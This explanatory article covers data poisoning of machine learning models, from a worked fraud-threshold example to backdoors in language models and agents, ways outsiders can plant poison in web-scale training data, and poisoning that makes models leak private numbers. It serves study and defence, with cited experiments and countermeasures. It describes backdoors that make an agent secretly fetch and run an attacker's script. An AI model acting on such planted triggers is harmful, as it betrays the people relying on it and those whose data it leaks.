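# Data poisoning of machine learning models: leaked data, biased recommendations and missed fraud

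## How training data can be corrupted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data to make the model behave as an attacker wants. The attacker may add, change or remove records. Almost any kind of model can be poisoned. A poisoned language model may reveal one person's private details to another. A poisoned recommender system, which chooses the products or videos to show a user, may promote whatever the attacker sells, and a poisoned fraud detector may miss the attacker's frauds. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Their *Adversarial Machine Learning* is the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues to give the field a common vocabulary.

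### Fitting a model to examples

A machine learning developer collects examples instead of writing rules by hand. The developer picks a general form for the model, with adjustable numbers called parameters, and trains it by running an algorithm that searches for the parameters with the lowest loss. The loss is a formula that measures how badly the model's answers fit the examples. For a fraud detector, each example is a past payment labeled "fraud" or "legitimate". A language model's developer first trains it without such labels to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection (pre-training), then trains it further on a smaller set for a particular use (fine-tuning).

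A training algorithm sets a model's parameters using only the training records, and false records count toward the loss in the same way as true ones. Anyone who supplies a record therefore influences the parameters, though usually only slightly.

A hypothetical fraud detector flags every payment above a single threshold, which training sets halfway between the average legitimate payment and the average fraud. The bank has ninety legitimate payments on file, all of €100, and a handful of frauds that average €900, so the threshold is €500. If ten payments of €900, falsely labelled legitimate, are added to the file, the legitimate average rises to (90 × 100 + 10 × 900) / 100 = €180, and the threshold rises to (180 + 900) / 2 = €540. The detector then misses a €520 fraud that it would have flagged before.

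More generally, if a share p of the records labelled legitimate are poison, each for an amount x, the threshold becomes 500 + p(x − 100)/2. With €900 records, the attacker needs a little over 5% of the records labelled legitimate to be poison to get the €520 fraud through. The amount matters as much as the share: a single record of €9,000 among a hundred raises the threshold to €544.50, more than the ten records of €900 did, though a clerk would be more likely to notice it. Averages are easy to shift in this way. If the bank had used the median, the middle value of the records, the ten poison samples would have changed nothing and the threshold would have stayed at €500. Some defences work on this principle by removing the records that fit worst. They have a drawback, since the median would be equally unaffected by ten honest customers who really do spend €900.

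Recall is the share of actual frauds that the detector flags, and a false positive is a legitimate case that it wrongly flags. Suppose the bank's file holds five frauds, of €520, €700, €900, €1,000 and €1,380, and five more of the same amounts arrive later. With a threshold of €500, the detector catches all five new frauds, for a recall of 100%. With a threshold of €540, it misses one, and recall falls to 80%. An honest purchase of €530, which used to be a false positive, is no longer flagged, so a manager who watched only false positives would think the detector had improved.

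### The attacker's problem

Researchers write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

Choose D_p to maximise A(θ*),

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D + D_p).

D is the clean training data, and D_p is the poison, the records that the attacker writes or alters. θ denotes the model's parameters, and L is the training loss, which depends on the parameters and the records. θ* denotes the parameters that result from training on the poisoned data. A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal.

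The inner line describes the developer, who trains the model honestly and gets θ*. The outer line describes the attacker, who cannot set θ* directly and can only choose records that lead the developer's training to the θ* the attacker wants. In the threshold example, θ is the pair of averages, and A might be the number of the attacker's frauds that pass. Computing an average is a simple case of loss minimisation, because the average is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the records. In practice the attacker also faces limits that the two lines leave out. The number of records is limited, and none can be so odd that someone throws it away.

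The problem is hard because A depends on the poison only through training. To score a candidate set D_p exactly, the attacker has to train a model on it, then train again for each new candidate. Mathematical shortcuts exist for simple models, and Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that solve the two-level problem for linear regression and for support vector machines, a classic kind of classifier. Those attacks may need full access to the model and its training data. Against large neural networks, attackers mostly settle for approximations, or skip the optimisation and write poison that plainly pushes the model in the direction they want. The ten €900 payments were poison of this last kind. D_p does not have to be large. Anand (2026) says in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model.

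### What the attacker wants from the model

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker steps in, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It divides goals into three categories familiar from computer security. An availability breakdown stops people from getting useful service, an integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information. For generative models, which produce text or images, it adds misuse, where the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions. Making a recommender push a chosen product or a detector pass a chosen fraud is an integrity violation. Leaked secrets are less obviously linked to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues tie poisoning of predictive models to availability and integrity, but for generative models their index also lists backdoor poisoning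 among the privacy compromises.

The crudest poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers supplied training messages that were marked as spam but filled with words from ordinary mail. The filter then flagged ordinary mail, and with enough false positives, users would turn it off. Damage this broad shows up in accuracy and recall, so an operator who checks those figures will usually catch it, though perhaps only after deployment.

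Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs chosen by the attacker, or on a group of inputs that share a feature, such as all payments to a particular shop. The rest of the model's behaviour barely changes, so its overall performance figures still look normal. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for attacks on groups. One partial remedy is differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any single record can influence the model. This reduces the effect of a few poison samples, but the model also learns less from a few informative honest ones, so accuracy may fall.

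A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the first published attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the later input, but can choose when the fault appears, and tests without the trigger won't reveal it.

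Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put general degradation and backdoors side by side. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small images, of handwritten digits in one set and of clothing in the other, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training records. In one series of runs they gave the chosen images random wrong labels. In the other they stamped a small white square on them and relabelled them all as one class. Some of the results for the digits:

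| Classifier | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, 20% of records with wrong labels | Accuracy, 20% of records with backdoor | Triggered images sent to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

Across both image sets and all three rates, the backdoor worked on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images. The random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to wrong labels at every rate, yet it was also the classifier that learned the backdoor perfectly on the digits, even at 5%. A classifier's resistance to wrong labels is therefore no evidence that it will resist a backdoor.

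The experiment shows the contrast clearly but supports few other conclusions. The images are tiny, the trigger is plainly visible, and 5% of all training records is far more than an outsider could usually supply. The wrong labels were random, whereas a real attacker would choose them. The experiment also used only one random seed, and on the clothing images the support vector machine did slightly better with 20% wrong labels than with 10%, presumably because of noise.

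### Injected records, flipped labels and honest labels

An attacker can reach the same aim with different kinds of poison. The ten €900 payments were injected records, new entries that the attacker wrote and labelled. They made up 10 of the 105 records in the bank's file, a poisoning rate of about 9.5%.

Label flipping gives training records the wrong label but leaves their other data unchanged. Suppose someone with access to the bank's file relabels the €520 fraud as legitimate. The average fraud rises to €995, the average legitimate payment rises to about €105, and the threshold becomes about €550. Flipping one label out of 95, about 1%, moves the threshold more than injecting ten records did, because frauds are rare and each one strongly affects their average. Real detectors are not built on averages of five payments, but fraud is also rare in real data, so the poisoning rate among frauds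 can be much higher than the rate across all records.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls what goes into a record, while somebody else labels it correctly. For example, an attacker could make ten genuine purchases of €900. The bank would correctly label them legitimate, and the threshold would move to €540 exactly as before. Checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic for many systems, such as malware detection, where anybody can submit a file and antivirus tools label it. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poison samples than those with false labels.

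### What the attacker knows and controls

The taxonomy for predictive models lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the training code or the inputs that the finished model receives, and the ability to query the model. Altering the parameters directly, for example by publishing a doctored model for others to download, is called model poisoning and requires no poisoned data.

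Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they control. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, design and settings. A white-box attacker on the invented bank could work out that six payments of €900 among a hundred labelled legitimate are enough to get the €520 fraud past the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. They could try payments of rising size and find that the blocks begin just above €500, but would not learn how the bank arrived at that figure. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial information, such as the type of model and a similar dataset. They can train a surrogate model, which imitates the target, and craft poison that works on it. The same poison often works on the target too.

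How much a published attack proves depends on these assumptions. White-box experiments measure the worst case, which defenders want to know, but they are weak evidence of what an outsider could do. Black-box attacks are more realistic and tend to be less precise. Random label flipping, for example, requires no knowledge of the model, but it may have to alter a large share of the data to ruin the model.

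### Attacks that leave the training data alone

Several other attacks can produce the same visible failure as poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker shapes an input to get past a fully trained, uncorrupted model. For example, a fraudster who guesses the €500 threshold and steals €490 has evaded the detector. Researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 built to deceive it, using simple tricks like cropping, masking and blurring.

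Prompt injection is specific to language models and does not change their parameters. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can insert instructions into the material. The attacker may be the user, or a third party who plants the text in a web page or email that the model later reads.

Sources differ on whether "poisoning" covers attacks on systems that look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant ones to the language model along with the question. An attacker who plants a document in the collection can steer the answers, and researchers have done it with a single document. This is often called knowledge base poisoning, but Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls something the model reads while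 in use rather than its training data. Stored memory raises the same issue. Some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling a model repeatedly, keep notes from one session to the next. OWASP, a software security organisation, lists "memory and context poisoning" as a separate risk, and Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary prompt injection because it persists across sessions. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a case set out by the security firm Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in unrelated work.

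NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition of its terminology on 9 November. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a separate index for them. Comments are open until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final one.

One way to tell these attacks apart is by what would undo the damage. If deleting a document or a memory entry restores the right answer, the model itself was not poisoned. Deleting every poison sample does not fix a poisoned model; the developer has to retrain or repair it. The distinction is less clear when data the model handles in use later becomes training data, as often happens. An agent's logs may be included in the next round of fine-tuning, and if a bank records a missed fraud as legitimate and then retrains on it, the evasion becomes a poison sample.

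## The 250-document experiment and the routes into web-scale training data

Earlier research on poisoning a language model's pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, because 0.1% of a very large collection is more text than an outsider could plausibly plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in the largest pre-training poisoning experiment up to that time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

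### What 250 documents did

The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison samples at random through each dataset and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

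The backdoor made a model produce gibberish. Each poison sample opened with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors appear only after the model has been trained to follow instructions.

They measured success by perplexity, a number for how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

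perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 passages it had never seen, with and without the trigger, and compared its continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since text that unpredictable is visibly broken.

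The attack failed with 100 poison samples but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Models began producing gibberish after training on somewhere between 100 and 250 poison samples, and the amount of clean text they had trained on by then made little difference.

The average poison sample was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model the poisoning rate was

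420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of tokens.

For the 600-million-parameter model, with its usual 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The attack worked on both models, although the poisoned share of their data differed by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pre-training from a checkpoint saved halfway through. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, the backdoor's success followed the number of poison samples the model had seen.

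It held for fine-tuning too. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 records to 100,000 hardly changed how many poison samples they needed. They also planted the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. There the attack passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poison samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. To these last runs they fitted the formula

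success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of records and β the number of poison samples among them. According to the formula, an attacker facing 100,000 records instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poison samples for the same success rate. It is a better guide to the trend than to the level, since it puts 80% success at 32 to 37 samples, fewer than the actual runs took. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. Across the settings the team tried, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90.

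### Why a count is worse news than a percentage

If an attacker needed 0.1% of the training tokens, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. If the developer collected ten times as much text, the attacker would need ten times as many documents. But if 250 documents are enough, the attacker's work stays the same as the collection grows, and a larger collection also includes more pages where outsiders can add text.

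In the bank example, the share of poison mattered because honest payments pulled the average back. A plausible but not established explanation for why clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor in the same way is that ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against what the poison taught it. Souly and colleagues also point to larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples, which would offset some dilution.

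How much this helps an attacker is debatable. Anthropic argued in its summary of the work that the number of documents was never attackers' main obstacle. It is harder to get a chosen page into a developer's training data at all, and an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and it does little harm. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the main experiment stopped at pre-training, while commercial models go through several more rounds of training before release. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

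An appendix to the paper gives some reason to doubt it. Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. But this training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer can do only for harms it already has in mind, such as answering dangerous requests.

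The most direct follow-up came a year later. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a much more harmful behaviour, in which an agent working at a computer's command line downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. All the later training was clean. It consisted of worked examples, then human preferences between answers, then rewards for completing command-line tasks. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's machine. After all the clean training, the agent issued the command on these shares of triggered prompts:

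| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The measure is generous to the attacker, since a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. The poisoned models still scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger. Documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as if describing how a system worked, produced the 92.7% success rate, while imitation chat transcripts that acted out the behaviour produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model something like a fact, and that later training on tool use never corrected it.

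So clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor, and in this experiment larger models kept it better. But the poison, at 0.1% of that collection, came to about 500,000 documents. When the team cut it to 2,500 documents, using the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full rate with the same random seed. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger result with a tenth as many documents. The team did not test so few documents with the file-path trigger, which might have worked better. Because every model read the same amount of text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data.

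*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent issue a hidden tool call, does separate the effect of the number of poison samples from that of their share of the data, for fine-tuning. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poison samples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the count matters more than the share, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The count needed was also more than ten times what the switch to German took in GPT-3.5 Turbo. "Near-constant" therefore seems to mean constant for a given behaviour and training method, with the figure of 250 applying to the gibberish backdoor.

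A third result from 2026 found the opposite effect of model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned small models to favour one company over a competitor, with no trigger. When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after ordinary instruction fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. One possible reason for the disagreement with Hu and colleagues is that clean fine-tuning affects a general preference in every conversation, while the clean data doesn't cover a backdoor. All of these models are small by commercial standards, so neither trend is strong evidence about the largest ones.

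### Getting poison into a web collection

These experimenters put the poison into the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out two ways an outsider could get it there.

The first route exploits expired domains. To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains later expire, and anybody can buy them and serve different images from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains and found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images. In a simulation on their own copy of the dataset, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen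 picture in 60% of trials.

They also bought some of these domains and logged the traffic, answering every request for an image with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

The second way is to poison text taken from Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism there within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site taken on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues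 estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in this way. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected edit limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Wikipedia is a small part of what models now read, however. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection, most of which comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They therefore studied reader comments, which let outsiders put text on pages they don't own. Of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed Dolma's filters for language and quality. Multiplied together,

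0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try almost 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Targeting only pages that already had comments would reduce that to about 6,300. These estimates are based on a single filtering system and don't account for spam protection, because the team posted nothing on real sites.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether poison survives when a developer has a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims. It would probably have removed Souly and colleagues' poison too, but misleading prose, such as the medical misinformation covered in a later section, would often survive.

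Organised campaigns reach these archives. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, counted about 40,000 English-language items from the Russian propaganda outlet Pravda in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects these items to skew the answers of future models, but the count doesn't measure that effect.

### Hashes, delays and provenance

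A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under SHA-256, the standard that Carlini and colleagues recommended. If the maintainer of a dataset publishes a hash for each image, the user's software can discard any image that no longer matches, so an attacker gains nothing by buying an expired domain.

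The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted the recommendation. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes, and a hash protects only users who turn the check on. Strict checking also discards usable images. In one older dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The rest had changed, often only through resizing or recompression.

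For Wikipedia, the team proposed randomizing the order in which articles are captured in the snapshot, or delaying each snapshot by a day to include volunteers' corrections. They estimated that volunteers undo 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

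Hashes do not protect against poison that was already on the page when the maintainer first recorded it. This is the usual situation with Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against. Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance instead, a record of where each piece of text came from. They propose that developers could strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anybody can post without an account, or flag text that appeared between one crawl and the next. The filters they examined, however, worked on whole documents and did not distinguish an article from the comments beneath it.

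### Poison Fountain and false search answers

In early January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage AI models on purpose. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead the crawlers that gather training data to a "practically endless stream" of poison, mostly computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The group's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species, and a source told the news site The Register that its members work for major American AI companies. (A later section takes up whether publishing poison is a crime.)

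The campaign drew on research suggesting that a small amount of poison goes a long way, as SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* notes. But the 250-document result gives it little support. Souly and colleagues' models wrote normally unless they met the trigger, while Poison Fountain has no trigger and aims to make models worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage of that kind by corrupting a share ε of the training tokens of small language models. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed

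Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a are constants fitted to the runs. Simple theory predicts a = 2. A small share of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and since the loss is flat at its lowest point, the harm grows with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they shifted with model size and training time. In every case, though, the damage depended on the share. To do the same harm to a similar model trained on ten times as much text, a campaign would need about ten times as much poison.

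Landymore does not establish how many sites have joined or whether AI companies can filter the material out, and none of the coverage of the campaign identifies a trained model that has become worse. Bugs in code may be less disruptive than its organizers hope, since developers already train models on web code that contains many accidental mistakes.

Protesters have had more visible success with search. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written answer with the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from JD Vance. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (2026) traced the error partly to the group, whose members had been spreading a story about Vance and rabies, and partly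 to the software mixing up its sources. DuckDuckGo uses models trained by other companies, and its software had gathered the false story from search results.

The same goes for an incident that Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes. A reporter published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place, and leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. No developer collects, filters and trains on new text that quickly, so the chatbots must have found the page through live search rather than in their training data.

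## Poisoned records that make a model reveal another person's secret

The poisoned models described so far produced something the attacker had chosen in advance, such as gibberish or a command. An attacker who wants a stranger's social security number doesn't know it in advance, so they need the model to learn it from the victim's record during training and repeat it when asked.

Language models sometimes reveal secrets without any poisoning because they memorise some training records, retaining them closely enough to reproduce them. Recovering these records by querying the finished model is called training-data extraction, and repetition in the training data makes it much easier. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data in which email addresses and phone numbers appeared between one and 50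 times. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the values that appeared ten times. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and VaultGemma 1B never did. A phone number that appears in only one or two records is therefore harder to extract, but poisoning can remove that protection.

### Earlier attacks, 2022 to 2024

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who can write to a training set can use that access to learn about other people's entries. Adding copies of a suspected record doesn't help, because the model would then be trained on that record whether or not the victim's copy was there. The attacker wants the victim's copy to change the finished model as much as possible. Outliers change it most, so the attacker tries to make the victim's record an outlier.

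With images, the team planted eight copies of a picture, all with the same wrong label. The model then had little confidence in the right label unless the victim's correctly labelled copy was also in the training data. The attack identified 59% of the pictures that were in the training set, up from 7% without poison, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of those that weren't. Poisoning increased the risk most for the pictures that had been hardest to identify.

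To test language models, the team hid a random six-digit number after a passage in a Wikipedia dataset of about 3 million tokens, then trained small versions of GPT-2 on the dataset. The attacker ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the model gave each one, relative to the probability from surrogate models that had never seen the secret. Without poisoning, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses. The median fell to 230 when the attacker chose an unusual passage to precede the secret and planted that passage 64 times with a false ending. The planted text made up about 0.3% of the dataset.

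Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, got models to write out the secret themselves. The poison was a set of ordinary-looking sentences that ended in invented personal details. Training on these sentences made a model more likely to memorise a real number that later appeared in a similar position. In most runs they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on emails from the energy company Enron, with a 12-digit secret that appeared twice. With fifty poison samples unrelated to the victim's record, the model reproduced all 12 digits in 10% of trials, compared with none without poison. The rate rose to about 40% when the attacker knew that a short biography would precede the secret and wrote the poison as a biography of somebody else.

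When Panda and colleagues planted the poison a third of the way through pre-training, the model still revealed about 30% of secrets after 10,000 further clean steps. But the poison had to come before the secret, and the attacker had to extract the secret soon after the model trained on it, because the model no longer retained it after about 1,000 training steps without it.

### A low point surrounded by decoys

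Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, made extraction far more reliable by shaping the model's loss around the secret. If x is the text before a secret and s is the secret, the loss of that completion is

L(s | x) = −log P(s | x),

where P is the probability that the model writes s after x. A model that found all nine-digit numbers equally likely would give each a probability of one in a billion, for a loss of about 20.7. A probability of 92% corresponds to a loss of only 0.08.

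The neighbourhood of a secret is the set of completions that differ from it in at most a chosen number of places. If the secret is a nine-digit number, each digit can change to nine others, so 9 × 9 = 81 neighbours differ in one digit, and another 2,916 differ in two.

Training on the victim's record lowers the loss of the true number. It also tends to lower the loss of other numbers, because the model learns what kind of thing belongs there. The attacker works against this second effect by adding decoys, records with the same surrounding text but false numbers. In the direct version of the attack, they also change what the training algorithm minimises to

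(loss on ordinary records) − α × (loss on decoys),

where α sets the strength of the poison. The minus sign makes training raise the loss of the decoys while it lowers the loss of everything else.

A general rule such as "a nine-digit number goes here" no longer works well, because it would make the decoys likely too. Avoiding numbers altogether doesn't work either, because the victim's record would then have a high loss. The model can keep the decoys unlikely and the loss on the victim's record low by giving almost all the probability to the one number in that record, which leaves every other number with a high loss.

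This explanation is plausible, and a measurement by Al Mamun and colleagues supports it, though they don't prove that training must end there. In successful attacks, the secret's loss was typically between 1% and 6% of the average loss of the numbers around it. The gap between these losses mattered more than how high the attacker pushed the decoys' loss.

However, an attacker who doesn't know the secret number can't list its 81 nearest neighbours, the numbers that differ from it by one digit. The decoys in the experiments carried random nine-digit numbers, which on average match the secret in fewer than one position. The chance that any of 100 decoys differs from the secret by only one digit is about eight in a million. The decoys must therefore make the model assign low probability to numbers in that field in general, with the true record as the exception.

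The underlying idea appeared earlier in *Forget to Flourish* (2024), which described an attacker who raises a pre-trained model's loss on noisy versions of some data so that the model leaks more after a victim fine-tunes it. The attacker has to limit the increase, because too large an increase would make the model useless and the victim would notice.

### Direct control and data-only poisoning

Al Mamun and colleagues invented 100 secrets, such as social security and credit card numbers, and tried to extract all of them from each of nine language models. They fully fine-tuned the six smaller models on Wikipedia text and a collection of text with personal details. They fine-tuned the three Llama models on about 51,000 question-and-answer records using LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains a small set of added parameters.

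An attacker who asks a model for a completion N times gets the secret at least once with probability

1 − (1 − P)^N.

With P above 50%, two attempts succeed more than 75% of the time. The shares of secrets that passed this threshold were:

| Model | No poison | Direct control of training | Poisoned data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 0% | 100% | 57% |
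| GPT-Neo (125 million) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Pythia (160 million) | 0% | 100% | 64% |
| OPT (250 million) | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 99% | 98% |

Direct control is model poisoning, because the attacker changes the training procedure as well as the data. It works almost perfectly, but few outsiders could do it. Someone who can rewrite a company's training code may also have easier ways to steal its records.

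An attacker who controls only the data has to get the same effect from an honest training run. At each step, the training algorithm makes a small change to the parameters, meant to lower the loss on the current records. An attacker who controls training directly can reverse that change for the decoys. The data-only attacker instead searches for text to put in front of each decoy, so that an ordinary step on the whole record moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as the reversed step would. They run this search on a surrogate model because they can't see the victim's parameters.

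The paper's introduction reports a success rate of up to 86% for this version on language models. Its results at the 50% threshold range from 54% to 100%, so 86% isn't the maximum, but it matches the average across the nine models at the looser 30% threshold. On three models that read images as well as text, the data-only attack pushed 83% to 90% of secrets past the 50% threshold.

In a test with GPT-2 Small and a single secret, the clean model gave the secret a probability of about 0.2%. Fifty decoys raised this to 9% and 100 raised it to 44%, but 500 or 1,000 made the attack weaker again, apparently by pushing the surrounding losses too high. At 100 decoys per secret, the most effective number, targeting all 100 secrets takes 10,000 decoys. That is about 16% of the records in the Llama runs, far more than an outsider could usually supply. An attacker after one person's number would need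 only about 0.2% of the records.

In both versions, the poisoned models' average scores on standard reasoning tests stayed within about three percentage points of the clean models' scores, so a developer who relied on those tests would see nothing wrong. Al Mamun and colleagues did not test a filter for garbled text, but one might detect the data-only attack better than those tests do, because the search picks the extra text for its effect on the parameters and doesn't keep it readable.

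### What the attacker already has to know

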